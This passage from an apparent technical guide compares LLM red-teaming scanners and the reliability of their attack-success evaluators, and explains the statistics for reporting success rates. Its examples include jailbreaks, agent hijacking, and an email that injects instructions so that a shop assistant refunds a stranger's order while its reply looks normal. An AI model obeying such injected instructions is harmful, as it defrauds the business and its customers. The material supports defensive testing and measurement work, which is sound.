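garak needs little more than the type and name of the target. Users can also choose the probes, the number of replies per prompt and a random seed, as garak's October 2026 command reference shows. Because it doesn't require a description of the application, it is quick to start, but a default scan will contain nothing specific to the shop. According to garak's *Reporting*, it writes a file of all attempts, a separate log of successful attacks and a summary page. The summary grades each result from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), both absolutely and in comparison with other recently tested models and systems. A good relative grade could still leave the shop with an unacceptable number of successful attacks.

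PyRIT has changed a good deal since 2024, when Brokman and colleagues described a framework in which models wrote and judged the attacks, without a formal report format. Microsoft's *PyRIT* now combines a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a programming framework, and can test a complete application over the web or by operating a browser. According to Microsoft, the team supplies a scenario, which bundles attacks, data and scoring; a target; and a configuration that connects them for each scan. The framework also allows more complicated routes, such as putting a hostile document in a storage account and then querying an assistant that reads from it. The shop's email and order rows require this kind of delivery. PyRIT keeps the conversations, scores and results in a database.

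Promptfoo uses three models: the target, one that writes attacks based on the application's context, and one that grades the target's replies. The team supplies the connection to the target and the context, then selects plugins and strategies. NVISO chose three access-control plugins, which produced plausible requests for confidential files from a user who had no right to them. Promptfoo shows passes and failures on a web page, with the grader's reason for each failure. Promptfoo also has a separate code scanner, documented in its *CLI Command*, which looks for weaknesses in source code but doesn't attack the assistant.

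Giskard sends the agent a starting message or a short conversation, and a judge model checks the reply (Giskard, *Tune a Scan Run*). The team supplies a description and the code that connects its agent to the scanner. Brokman and colleagues found nine pairs of attackers and evaluators in the 2024 version. The current package has separate ready-made scans for vulnerabilities and quality, and Giskard's *Scan API* lists a bridge to third-party scanners. For Giskard Hub, the company's commercial platform, Rivera Campos (2025) announced agents that adapt their attacks during a conversation, with more than 40 probes, in *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming*. Reviewers of "Giskard" should therefore specify which product they tested.

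Inspect leaves most choices to the team. A test consists of a dataset of inputs, a solver that determines how each input is handled, and a scorer. According to UK AISI, the scorer can be custom code that examines an isolated test environment, so the shop could check whether a refund had gone through. The standard measures in UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* are accuracy and its standard error. The team must decide whether "correct" means that the attack worked or that the assistant resisted it, and apply that definition consistently. Inspect also lets users save replies and score them later, or rescore old logs with a better evaluator. If Inspect cannot read a grader model's verdict, UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* specifies that the attempt remains unscored, so it isn't counted as a pass.

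Two of these tools may run some of the same attacks. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scan* includes a family of scenarios named Garak, and Giskard's bridge is for running other scanners. The team should compare the prompts in the logs before counting a second clean report as new evidence.

### Who does the scoring

CSET found scorers based on AI models in over half of the evaluation tools. These scorers judge meaning better than keyword searches do, and they are much faster than people. But CSET found no tool with explicit infrastructure for human scoring, and no discussion of the scorers' reliability in any tool's documentation. A team could therefore get a precise-looking success rate with no indication of how often the scorer was wrong.

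Some of the documentation has since improved. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how its developers check detectors against labelled replies, though people labelled only some of the replies and models labelled the rest. The developers also acknowledge that they have not checked every detector this way. In April 2026, Microsoft described how it compares PyRIT's scorers with human judgements. Brokman and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that PyRIT offered a way to evaluate its own evaluator, so CSET's finding may partly reflect how hard such material was to find.

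Support for human scoring has improved less clearly. PyRIT's graphical interface supports human-led testing, and Inspect lets a person edit a score after a run. Neither feature by itself ensures that a second person reviews a doubtful verdict or that anyone settles a disagreement. The shop can manage this with a spreadsheet of exported conversations if someone has time to read them.

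## How tools decide that an attack succeeded

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the evaluator labels as successes, and the evaluator can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a failed attack labelled as a success, and a developer may spend an afternoon looking for a flaw that isn't there. A false negative is a successful attack labelled as a failure. False negatives are usually worse for a product team, because someone will eventually investigate a reported success, while few people read hundreds of replies that a tool has marked as safe.

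### String matching

The simplest evaluators search the reply for fixed words. Some look for evidence that the attack worked, such as the marker phrase from the shop's system prompt. Others look for evidence that it failed, usually a refusal, and count every other reply as a success. garak has an evaluator of the second kind, which works only in English and uses keywords from ChatGPT's refusals in a public collection of conversations.

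A text search takes little computing power, gives the same verdict every time, and makes the reason for that verdict clear. But it depends on exact wording. Suppose a customer demands 120 dollars and the shop's assistant replies, "A colleague has to approve anything above 50 dollars, so I've passed your request on." The customer has received nothing, but an evaluator that searches for stock refusal phrases would find none and report a successful attack. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same kind of false positive, in which a keyword evaluator counted a reply as a success and a language model correctly read it as a refusal.

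Brokman and colleagues give examples of false negatives. In one test, a jailbroken model said it was "able and willing to make unethical content". Giskard's evaluator treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal and recorded a failed attack. In another, garak's evaluator searched for "ANTI-DAN:", a name from the attack prompt followed by a colon, and missed a reply that used the name without the colon.

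### Language models as judges

A model-based evaluator receives the reply, instructions for recognising a successful attack, and usually the attack or its goal. Song (2026) recalls in *Scoring Scorers* that Microsoft's PyRIT began with string matching and moved to model-based evaluators because string matching didn't work for more complex tests.

Model judges can handle unfamiliar wording, but they also make mistakes. Brokman and colleagues describe a false negative in PyRIT, where an attack asked the target for two answers to each question, one standard and one jailbroken. The target refused in the first answer and gave the forbidden advice in the second. The judge identified the advice but treated any refusal in the reply as evidence that the attack had failed. They also describe a false positive in Giskard, which had a model write requirements for the target's replies. One requirement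 was a way for users to report problems. When the target properly refused to explain how to hack into a school's computers, the judge marked the refusal as a failure because it didn't include a way to report problems.

The question a judge model is asked can matter as much as the choice of model. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares PyRIT's evaluators with human labels on recall, the share of real successes that an evaluator finds, and precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. When GPT-4o judged whether the target had refused, and PyRIT counted every non-refusal as a success, recall was 96 per cent and precision 76 per cent. When GPT-4o judged whether the reply achieved the attacker's goal, recall was 70 per cent and precision 89 per cent. Asking about refusal therefore missed fewer successful attacks but produced more false alarms. One reason for the false alarms is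 that a reply can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful, as Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*.

Microsoft lists a second goal-based evaluator that uses the same model and randomness setting but had a recall of only 55 per cent. According to Song, the instructions and scoring rubric help define an evaluator, so PyRIT stores accuracy results separately for each configuration. A buyer who is told only that a tool "uses GPT-4o as a judge" therefore knows little about how accurate its verdicts are.

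Mu tested whether more structured instructions help by running six published evaluators on two sets of hand-labelled replies, with the same language model as judge wherever an evaluator needed one. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3 per cent of one set and 95.2 per cent of the other. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is, came second on both. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse.

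On the second set, JailbreakBench's judge still agreed with people on 85.5 per cent of the 330 replies, but an evaluator that always answered "failed" would have scored 78 per cent, because only 73 of the replies were successful attacks. The published figures imply that the judge reported 85 successes, of which 30 were false. Both sets are small and in English, and one came from the work that introduced JADES. JADES also came first on the other set, so being tested on a set from the same work is unlikely to explain the whole result.

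A cheaper alternative to a general-purpose judge is a trained classifier, a smaller model that developers have trained on labelled examples to make one kind of decision. garak now includes one that detects refusals. Its developers trained it on about 19,900 artificial examples, and it can run on an ordinary processor. It should recognise more phrasings than a keyword list does, but it still detects only whether the model refused.

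### Human review

Human grading is the usual standard for measuring automated evaluators, but it is slow. According to Song, Microsoft needed months to collect and grade several hundred examples with help from its own red team and outside specialists.

People also disagree with each other. In one of Mu's two sets, three people labelled each reply as failed, partly successful or successful. Their agreement was 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is strong agreement by the standard in Microsoft's documentation, but some of an evaluator's apparent errors still come from doubtful labels.

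Often the problem is an unclear criterion. If the shop's assistant writes "I'm sure we can sort out a refund for you", one employee may call it a false promise and another politeness. A better judge model won't settle the disagreement, because the shop hasn't decided what counts as a promise.

### What four scanners reported about the same model

In October 2024, Brokman and colleagues published what they believed to be the first hands-on comparison of open-source scanners. They tested four language models with garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, a Meta tool that focuses on models that write code. They used about 5,000 prompts in all and labelled 1,045 replies by hand to see how often the tools' evaluators were right.

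All four tools made substantial errors. In the worst case, garak's evaluators misjudged 37 per cent of successful attacks. Giskard and PyRIT, which relied more on model judges, were more reliable overall. The researchers excluded replies whose outcome was unclear. This made their labels more dependable but probably made the evaluators look better than they would on a full log.

The tools gave very different impressions of how easily someone could jailbreak GPT-4o:

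| Tool | Jailbreak prompts | Reported success rate | Error margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 16.8 |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 8.9 |
| Giskard | 90 | 8% | 3.1 |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 49% | 14.3 |

Part of the difference comes from the attacks, because each tool sent its own prompts. Weak or outdated attacks produce a low success rate even with a perfect evaluator. The rest of the difference comes from the evaluators, which differ in what they count as a success and in how often they are wrong.

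The error margins suggest that mistakes by the evaluators cannot explain the whole gap. Taken at face value, they put garak's rate between 38 and 72 per cent and PyRIT's between 0 and 18 per cent, so the ranges don't overlap. But the margins are rough, because there are on average only about 26 hand labels for each combination of attack type and model. So few labels could hardly establish some of the margins elsewhere in the results, which are below 0.2 percentage points.

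These figures are too old to show which tool is best now, but they do show that jailbreak rates from different tools aren't comparable, even when the tools tested the same model. Measuring how much the evaluator alone contributes to the difference requires running different evaluators on the same attacks and replies.

### The same replies with a different evaluator

Erez and colleagues did this in March 2026 with garak 0.13.2. They used 25 of its attack categories against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They ran every scan three times, with up to 100 prompts per category, and collected about 23,000 replies.

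Garak's default evaluators, which mostly use fixed rules such as string matching, then judged each reply. So did Grok 4.1, an xAI language model given general instructions for recognising a successful attack. The two disagreed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In those six, the reported success rate depended mainly on which evaluator was used.

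To find out which evaluator was wrong, the researchers had a third model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 disputed categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. The default evaluators matched its labels 72 per cent of the time on average, and Grok 89 per cent. Two other judge models also beat the defaults, GPT-4o at 85 per cent and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 82 per cent. A majority vote among Grok, GPT-4o and Phi-4 reached 88 per cent, slightly worse than Grok alone.

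The averages hide large differences between categories:

| What the attack tries to get from the model | Default evaluator correct | Grok 4.1 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malicious code | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Engagement with controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Text hidden in an encoding | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Memorised training text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Known virus and spam signatures | 100.0% | 97.8% |

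An evaluator that is right 2 per cent of the time does far worse than chance, so its errors can't be random. It must have been testing for something quite different from what GPT-5.2 counted as success. However, the default evaluators beat Grok in four of the 22 categories, including the last two in the table. A virus signature is a fixed string, so a text search is the right way to check whether a reply contains it. In the controversial-topics category, neither evaluator did much better than chance. Erez and colleagues suggest that in such cases the definition of success may be ambiguous, and that the attack may need rewriting or removing.

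### The cost of better verdicts

Because the weak evaluators were concentrated in certain categories, replacing a few of them did most of the good. Erez and colleagues replaced the default evaluators with Grok in stages, beginning with those that would gain the most:

| Evaluators replaced | Accuracy | Added cost per scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | None |
| The first few | 81.9% | $0.15 |
| The next group as well | 88.6% | $1.66 |
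| All in the 22 categories | 89.3% | $5.25 |

Accuracy peaked at 89.9 per cent after 17 replacements, then fell to 89.3 per cent because the remaining default evaluators were better than Grok. This difference is small, and the researchers chose the order of replacement using the same replies on which they measured accuracy, which favours selective replacement. The saving is therefore more credible than the extra accuracy. Replacing some evaluators gave almost all of the benefit for less than a third of the cost of replacing them all.

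The original scan cost between 14 and 15 dollars, and even full replacement added only about a third to that. The added cost was low partly because Grok answered only yes or no. Asking for a reason costs more, but Brokman and colleagues found that such explanations help people trace a judge's mistakes. Costs also depend on the attacks. In one category, where the attack sits inside a long document, the prompts accounted for 47 per cent of all the text the judge had to read. A team that tests its assistant with attacks in long emails and attachments could therefore pay more than these figures suggest.

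### How far to trust these results

The 72 and 89 per cent figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2, and only a small part of its work was checked by a person. The first author labelled 200 replies, and GPT-5.2 agreed with him on 93 per cent of them. It wrongly reported ten successes and missed four. The 200 replies covered 25 categories, or about eight each, which is too few to confirm the accuracy figures for any one category. Seven of the ten false successes came from two categories, encodings and a test involving terminal control codes.

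Grok and GPT-5.2 may also share biases that a text search doesn't have, which would make Grok look more accurate than it is. Shared biases could explain a gap of a few points, but are unlikely to explain one as wide as the gap for malicious code.

Both scanner studies come from Fujitsu's research arm and share two authors, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Mu, who has no link to Fujitsu, also found large differences between evaluators on identical replies, though not in garak or any other scanner. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains that such differences are expected because a keyword rule, a refusal classifier and a model with written criteria can use different definitions of success, or make different errors with the same definition.

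garak has changed since as well. Besides its refusal classifier, it offers garak users model judges that check either for a refusal or for whether the attack achieved its goal. A team should look up which evaluator its own version uses for each attack before assuming that the 2026 accuracy figures apply.

### How a team can check its own evaluators

Published accuracy figures come from other people's applications, so the shop needs to label a sample of replies from its own. It can start by running a second evaluator over the saved replies from a scan, as Erez and colleagues did, and noting the attack categories where the two evaluators often disagree. It should label replies in those categories first, but it still needs a few labels in the others because the evaluators can both be wrong even when they agree.

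For each category, the team should sample the reported successes and the reported failures separately, because a random sample may contain hardly any successes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of how well models resist jailbreaks, did this for part of its 600-reply sample, with equal numbers of each. A balanced sample doesn't reflect the proportions of successes and failures in the full set of results, so the team has to scale the counts back up.

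Suppose a scan of the shop's chat window produces 1,000 replies, and the evaluator reports 50 as successful attacks and 950 as failures. The team labels all 50 reported successes and a random sample of 50 reported failures. It finds that 40 of the reported successes are real and that two of the sampled failures are successful attacks.

| | Reported successes | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in the scan | 50 | 950 |
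| Replies labelled by hand | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes among those labelled | 40 | 2 |
| Estimated real successes in the scan | 40 | 38 |

The team labelled 50 of the 950 reported failures and found two missed attacks, which suggests about 38 missed attacks overall. The evaluator has therefore found only about half of an estimated 78 successful attacks. Because the estimate rests on only two cases, the real number missed could plausibly lie anywhere between about 5 and 130. If a decision depends on this number, the team should label more of the reported failures.

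The labellers should work from the written failure criteria without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. Ideally, two people label each reply independently. If they disagree, they should discuss the reply and, if necessary, rewrite the criterion and relabel the replies it affects. The team should count the replies that remain ambiguous instead of discarding them, because the evaluator will have to judge such replies in every scan.

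*AI Security Leaderboard* adds a second round where people relabel every case on which the evaluator and the first human label differed, again without seeing the earlier labels. This catches careless labelling, but it also tends to overstate the evaluator's accuracy, because nobody rechecks the cases where the person and the evaluator made the same mistake.

The team should then work out the rates of missed attacks and false alarms for each category. The evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* agreed with people on 89 per cent of replies overall, but missed 33 per cent of successful jailbreaks about biology and 11 per cent of those about cyber attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that if errors vary between attack methods, they can change which attack appears most effective. For categories that involve money or customer data, the shop should accept more false alarms in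 order to miss fewer attacks, since someone will check reported successes anyway.

Only the evaluators that do badly need replacing. The replacement could be a better search pattern, a classifier or a model judge with a question written for that attack. For wrong refunds, the shop already relies on the payment record. The team should test each candidate on labelled replies that nobody used to write its instructions, and keep the old evaluator if the old one does better. PyRIT can run this comparison on a team's own file of labelled replies, and Microsoft recommends scoring each reply at least three times to see how much a judge's verdicts vary. garak gives a margin of uncertainty for an evaluator only if there are at least 50 labelled replies, a sensible minimum for each category here too.

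At a minute per reply, one person would need ten hours to label 100 replies in each of six categories. If the supplier later updates the judge model, or a colleague edits its instructions, the attack success rate may change even though the assistant hasn't. Running the updated judge on the same labelled replies shows whether its accuracy has changed.

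## What an attack success rate can and cannot show

A team that has checked its evaluators knows roughly how many attacks succeeded in one scan. It usually wants to draw a broader conclusion, such as that the new build of the shop's assistant is safer than the old one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often fail to support such conclusions. They treat a reported rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under stated conditions. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. Comparing two rates makes sense only if their estimands are comparable and each rate is a valid measure of its own estimand.

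The first condition is obvious in medicine. Comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with an old treatment's three-year rate wouldn't show which is better, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues find that similarly flawed comparisons are common in jailbreak research. To avoid them, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which attack goals the test cases represent, and the conditions of the attack, including how many attempts the attacker gets.

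A tester can confirm a single flaw without measuring an attack success rate. If they can repeatedly get the shop's assistant to pay a forbidden refund, the shop has a flaw to fix, even if the overall rate is low.

### One attempt or many

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. The probability that K independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is:

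1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a real comparison. The inventors of a jailbreak method reported a success rate of 89 per cent for it and 31 per cent for a rival method on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method collected 392 replies to each harmful request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the evaluator to judge. The rival method got only one reply per request. With 392 replies, even a request with a 1 per cent chance of success per reply will almost certainly succeed at least once. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two figures.

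Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition achieves alone. They sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to a version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, reported 88 per cent for the best method on that model. The two studies used different evaluators, so the gap means little. But if a method scores only slightly higher than plain repetition, most of its score may come from the number of tries.

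Both rates are useful if the team reports which one it measured. The one-attempt rate describes how often a first try gets through. The K-attempt rate is closer to a persistent fraudster's chance of success, and K should match the number of tries the shop's controls allow. If the shop locks an account after ten refused refund requests, a fraudster with one account gets ten tries, and a test that allows 392 would exaggerate his chances.

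A team can't reliably calculate the success rate over many attempts by putting the average one-attempt rate into the formula. For example, two sets of 100 attack cases can both have an average one-attempt rate of 1 per cent. In the first set, every case succeeds 1 per cent of the time. In the second, one case always succeeds and the other 99 never do. After 100 attempts at each case, about 63 cases in the first set will have succeeded at least once, but only one in the second. If attempts at each case are independent, the formula applied to the average gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower.

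Real results fall between these extremes. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests that repeated attempts to take over AI agents. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, repetition raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attack had a 57 per cent chance of working each time, three independent attempts would give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. A rise to only 80 per cent after three or more attempts therefore suggests that some attacks hardly ever worked.

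Measuring a 100-attempt success rate directly takes 100 attempts at every case. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead estimates it from a few attempts per case. The method gives each harmful request its own success probability, fits a curve (a beta distribution) to the results, and extrapolates to a larger number of attempts. The estimate depends on the curve having the right shape, and a few attempts per case provide little evidence about cases where attacks succeed once in a thousand attempts.

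### Test prompts that break no rule

Even a correctly calculated rate can measure the wrong thing if the test cases don't represent the harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests from the earlier study, which were written to violate the usage policies of large AI suppliers. Without a jailbreak, these requests "succeeded" between 31 and 52 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and 80 to 94 per cent of the time in some categories.

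Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy of the time, answering two would clearly be acceptable, and the other seven were borderline. Most asked whether the model could do something forbidden, without supplying the details it would need to do it. Yet the earlier study had reported that jailbreaks against two OpenAI models were most successful in this category, at over 80 per cent. Another reader might classify some of the seven borderline requests differently, but hardly enough to support that conclusion.

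The shop could have the same problem with the generic attack set it uses for forbidden content. If the set counts any answer about an election as a failure, but the shop's written list doesn't ban the subject, the attack success rate measures how often the assistant breaks somebody else's policy. Someone should read the cases and remove any request the assistant could fulfill without breaking the shop's rules.

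Comparing attack success rates between kinds of harm is even less reliable. Suppose attacks succeed in 2 per cent of the shop's refund tests and 10 per cent of its forbidden-content tests. The assistant may be better at resisting refund attacks, or the team may have written weaker ones. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another.

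### How the evaluator's errors change the rate

An evaluator's effect on the reported rate depends on three quantities:

- **α** is the true rate, the share of attempts that really succeed.
- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is the evaluator's recall, the share of real successes that it reports.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of real failures that the evaluator wrongly reports as successes.

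Real successes make up a share α of all attempts, and the evaluator reports a fraction TPR of them. Real failures make up the remaining 1 − α, and it reports a fraction FPR of those. On average over many scans, therefore:

expected reported rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores. In their example, attacks on each system succeed 50 per cent of the time, and the evaluator judges 80 per cent of the replies from each correctly. Yet the measured attack success rate is 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second. These figures imply that the evaluator has a TPR of 76 per cent and an FPR of 16 per cent on the first system, and 90 and 30 per cent on the second. A vendor who quotes only the evaluator's overall accuracy leaves out the TPR and FPR for each system, which are needed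 to compare the scores.

Evaluator errors can reverse the ranking of two models. In a study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based evaluator gave attack success rates of 24 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40 per cent against its Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model-based judge gave 64 per cent against Haiku and 36 per cent against Sonnet.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. With a true positive rate of 90 per cent, a false positive rate of 5 per cent and a true attack success rate of 1 per cent, the expected reported rate is 5.85 per cent. About 85 per cent of the reported successes would be false alarms.

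A team that knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate from the reported rate R:

α = (R − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the system that scored 60 per cent, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50 per cent, which is the true rate. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges and adds a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the data.

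Suppose the shop has hand-labelled 100 replies where the attack succeeded and 100 where it failed. The evaluator marks 90 of the successes and 5 of the failures as successful attacks. In a scan of 1,000 independent attempts, it then marks 120 as successful, or 12 per cent. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2 per cent. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 1.5 to 13 per cent.

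A larger scan would barely narrow that interval, because about four fifths of the variance comes from estimating the FPR from only 100 labelled failed attacks. Labelling more failed attacks would narrow it much more. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot sample each of successful and failed attacks, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

If the same evaluator reported only 4 per cent, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. A rate cannot be negative, so the team would record it as zero. False alarms alone could explain all the successes the evaluator reported, but some attacks may still have succeeded.

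A simpler approach for rare harms is to have people check every reported success and discard the false ones. The FPR is then effectively zero, and the team only has to divide the confirmed rate by the TPR. In the example, checking all 120 reported successes would leave about 74, a confirmed rate of 7.4 per cent. Dividing that by 0.90 gives 8.2 per cent again, without relying on an uncertain FPR.

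The correction works badly with a poor evaluator. If the evaluator's true positive rate is 40 per cent and its false positive rate is 30 per cent, dividing by the difference turns a one-point error in the reported rate into a ten-point error in the corrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) therefore recommends reporting this difference, known as Youden's J, before relying on a corrected figure. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to test whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. It finds that if the evaluator is weak enough, a team does better to ignore it and rely on a small set of human labels.

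Reusing one set of error rates for two systems can be worse than not correcting at all. Fiedler had judge models mark two language models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. In the worse of the two subjects he examined in detail, using the same error rates to correct both models' scores gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate. He studied exam answers rather than attacks, but the same algebra applies. If the shop's new build declines requests in a chattier style, an evaluator that looks for refusals may raise more false alarms. The team should therefore label some replies from each build.

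### How much a clean scan can show

Suppose the shop makes 300 independent attempts to obtain a wrong refund and none succeeds. The usual standard error, which measures how much a rate would vary by chance between samples, is √(R(1 − R)/n), where R is the measured success rate and n is the number of attempts. Here R is zero, so the standard error is also zero, as if the team had proved that the attack never works.

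The 300 failed attempts give an upper bound on the attack's true success rate. If that rate were 1 per cent, all 300 would fail only 4.9 per cent of the time, so the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. When no attempt succeeds, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

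Even if the success rate is below 1 per cent, an attacker who keeps trying may eventually succeed. The 1 per cent bound also assumes that the evaluator detects every successful attack. If it detects only half of them, the bound rises to about 2 per cent. The shop avoids this problem for refunds by checking the payment record.

The assumption of independence fails more often. Repeated attempts at one attack case share the same wording, goal and entry point. If ten attempts have failed, the eleventh will probably fail too, and it provides almost no information about other attacks. Suppose the 300 attempts were 60 cases with five attempts each. In the extreme where each case either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, and the upper bound is about 5 per cent. With ten cases and 30 attempts each, it is about 26 per cent. For most real tests, the upper bound falls between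 these figures and the original 1 per cent.

Treating related test cases as independent makes results look too precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for tests that contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. Accounting for the groups made the standard error about three times as large in one test, but only 10 per cent larger in another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a more recent finding that standard errors from typical testing pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

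The simplest remedy is to calculate the share of successful attempts for each case and treat that share as one observation. Another is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the team's results to see how much the rate varies. Each sample must consist of whole cases with all their repeats, as in the Python library *evalci* (2026). Rephrasings of an attack should be grouped with the original.

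Repeating attempts on the same cases still makes the average more precise. In an example from Miller, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across cases, making four attempts at each case instead of one halves the variance of the average. Using the same number of calls to test four times as many cases once each would cut it to a quarter. A team that wants an average rate should therefore add new cases before repeating old ones, but it needs repeats to measure a K-attempt rate.

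Miller also warns against lowering the model's temperature (how randomly it picks tokens) just to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour under test. Erez and colleagues set it to zero so that differences between evaluators would stand out. That suited their purpose, but it made their three runs of each scan nearly identical, so their 23,000 replies amount to far fewer independent observations.

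### Comparing two builds

Suppose attacks succeed in 20 of 500 independent attempts against the shop's old build and 10 of 500 against the new one. The rate has fallen from 4 to 2 per cent, but that alone does not show that the assistant is twice as safe.

To test this, the team squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 1.08 percentage points for the difference. The two-point difference is 1.86 times as large, for a p-value of about 0.06. If the builds were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 6 per cent of such comparisons, just above the conventional 5 per cent threshold. The 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 4.1 points to an increase of 0.1, so the new build may well be better, but the data are too weak to establish it.

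The test was too small. Even if the true rates were exactly 4 and 2 per cent, 500 attempts against each build would detect the difference less than half the time. Under Miller's sample-size formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting it requires about 1,140 independent attempts per build.

Running the same cases against both builds can reduce that number. Suppose the 500 attempts were 500 different cases, and eight of them succeeded against both builds, twelve only against the old build and two only against the new one. The totals are still 20 and 10, but only 14 cases changed, and 12 of those changed for the better. A split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would happen by chance about 1 per cent of the time. The benefit of pairing depends on the same attacks succeeding against both builds. If none had done so here, pairing would have made almost no difference.

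How the team chose its cases can also bias the comparison. If it developed its attacks by trying them on the old build and keeping those that worked, the new build will look safer even if nothing has changed. An attack with a 10 per cent chance of success may enter the collection after one lucky attempt, but will fail nine times out of ten even on the old build. The team should rerun such cases on both builds and compare those results.

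Making more comparisons also raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists. The shop has tests in 21 cells of its coverage matrix. If the two builds are identical and the team compares them in every cell at the 5 per cent level, it has about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference, assuming the cells are independent. *evalci* adjusts for this across all of a team's comparisons, including any the team might prefer to leave out.

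### What a test report has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that many studies define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. For a reader to interpret a rate, the report has to state:

- **The system:** the build, model version, temperature and tools, and whether the runtime filter was on.
- **The attack cases:** how many there were, where they came from, which rule a success would break, and whether anyone had tuned them against this system.
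- **The attempts:** how many the tool made at each case, and whether it stopped after the first success.
- **The rate:** whether it is a share of attempts or of cases, with the raw counts.
- **The evaluator:** its version and criterion, its TPR and FPR on this system, and the number of hand labels behind them.
- **The uncertainty:** an interval, and how the calculation treated repeats and rephrasings.
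- **The gaps:** attempts that crashed, timed out or received no verdict.

For the shop, an entry might read: "We tested build 14 with production settings and the filter on. We wrote 300 refund cases before testing and attempted each one five times by chat. Twelve cases (4 per cent) succeeded at least once. The 95 per cent interval, counting each case once, is 2.3 to 6.9 per cent. We identified successes from the payment record and lost no attempts."

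## Testing applications that retrieve data and take actions

The shop counts wrong refunds from its payment record because the assistant's replies may not mention them. A customer might ask when her parcel will arrive and get the correct answer, while the assistant also refunds a stranger's order because an email contained instructions to do so. An evaluator that reads only the reply would mark this test as passed. A reply can also overstate the harm. If the assistant writes "I've refunded you" after the refund code has rejected its request, the shop has made a false promise but hasn't lost any money.

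Attackers have good reason to keep an agent's reply looking normal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked AI agents through indirect prompt injection. An attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and the attack met rules on concealment. Participants succeeded 8,648 times.

### Retrieved data and memory

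Retrieval can fail before the model writes anything. Suppose a customer, Ana, asks about her order, and the search also returns another customer's record. Even if the model ignores that record and answers correctly, OWASP counts this as a failure because the search released data Ana had no right to see. The team can test for this without the model by searching the index with each customer's credentials and checking which records come back.

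OWASP also recommends checking that corrections and deletions reach the search index and any cache. If the shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 but the old help article stays in the cache, the assistant may promise refunds that the shop no longer gives.

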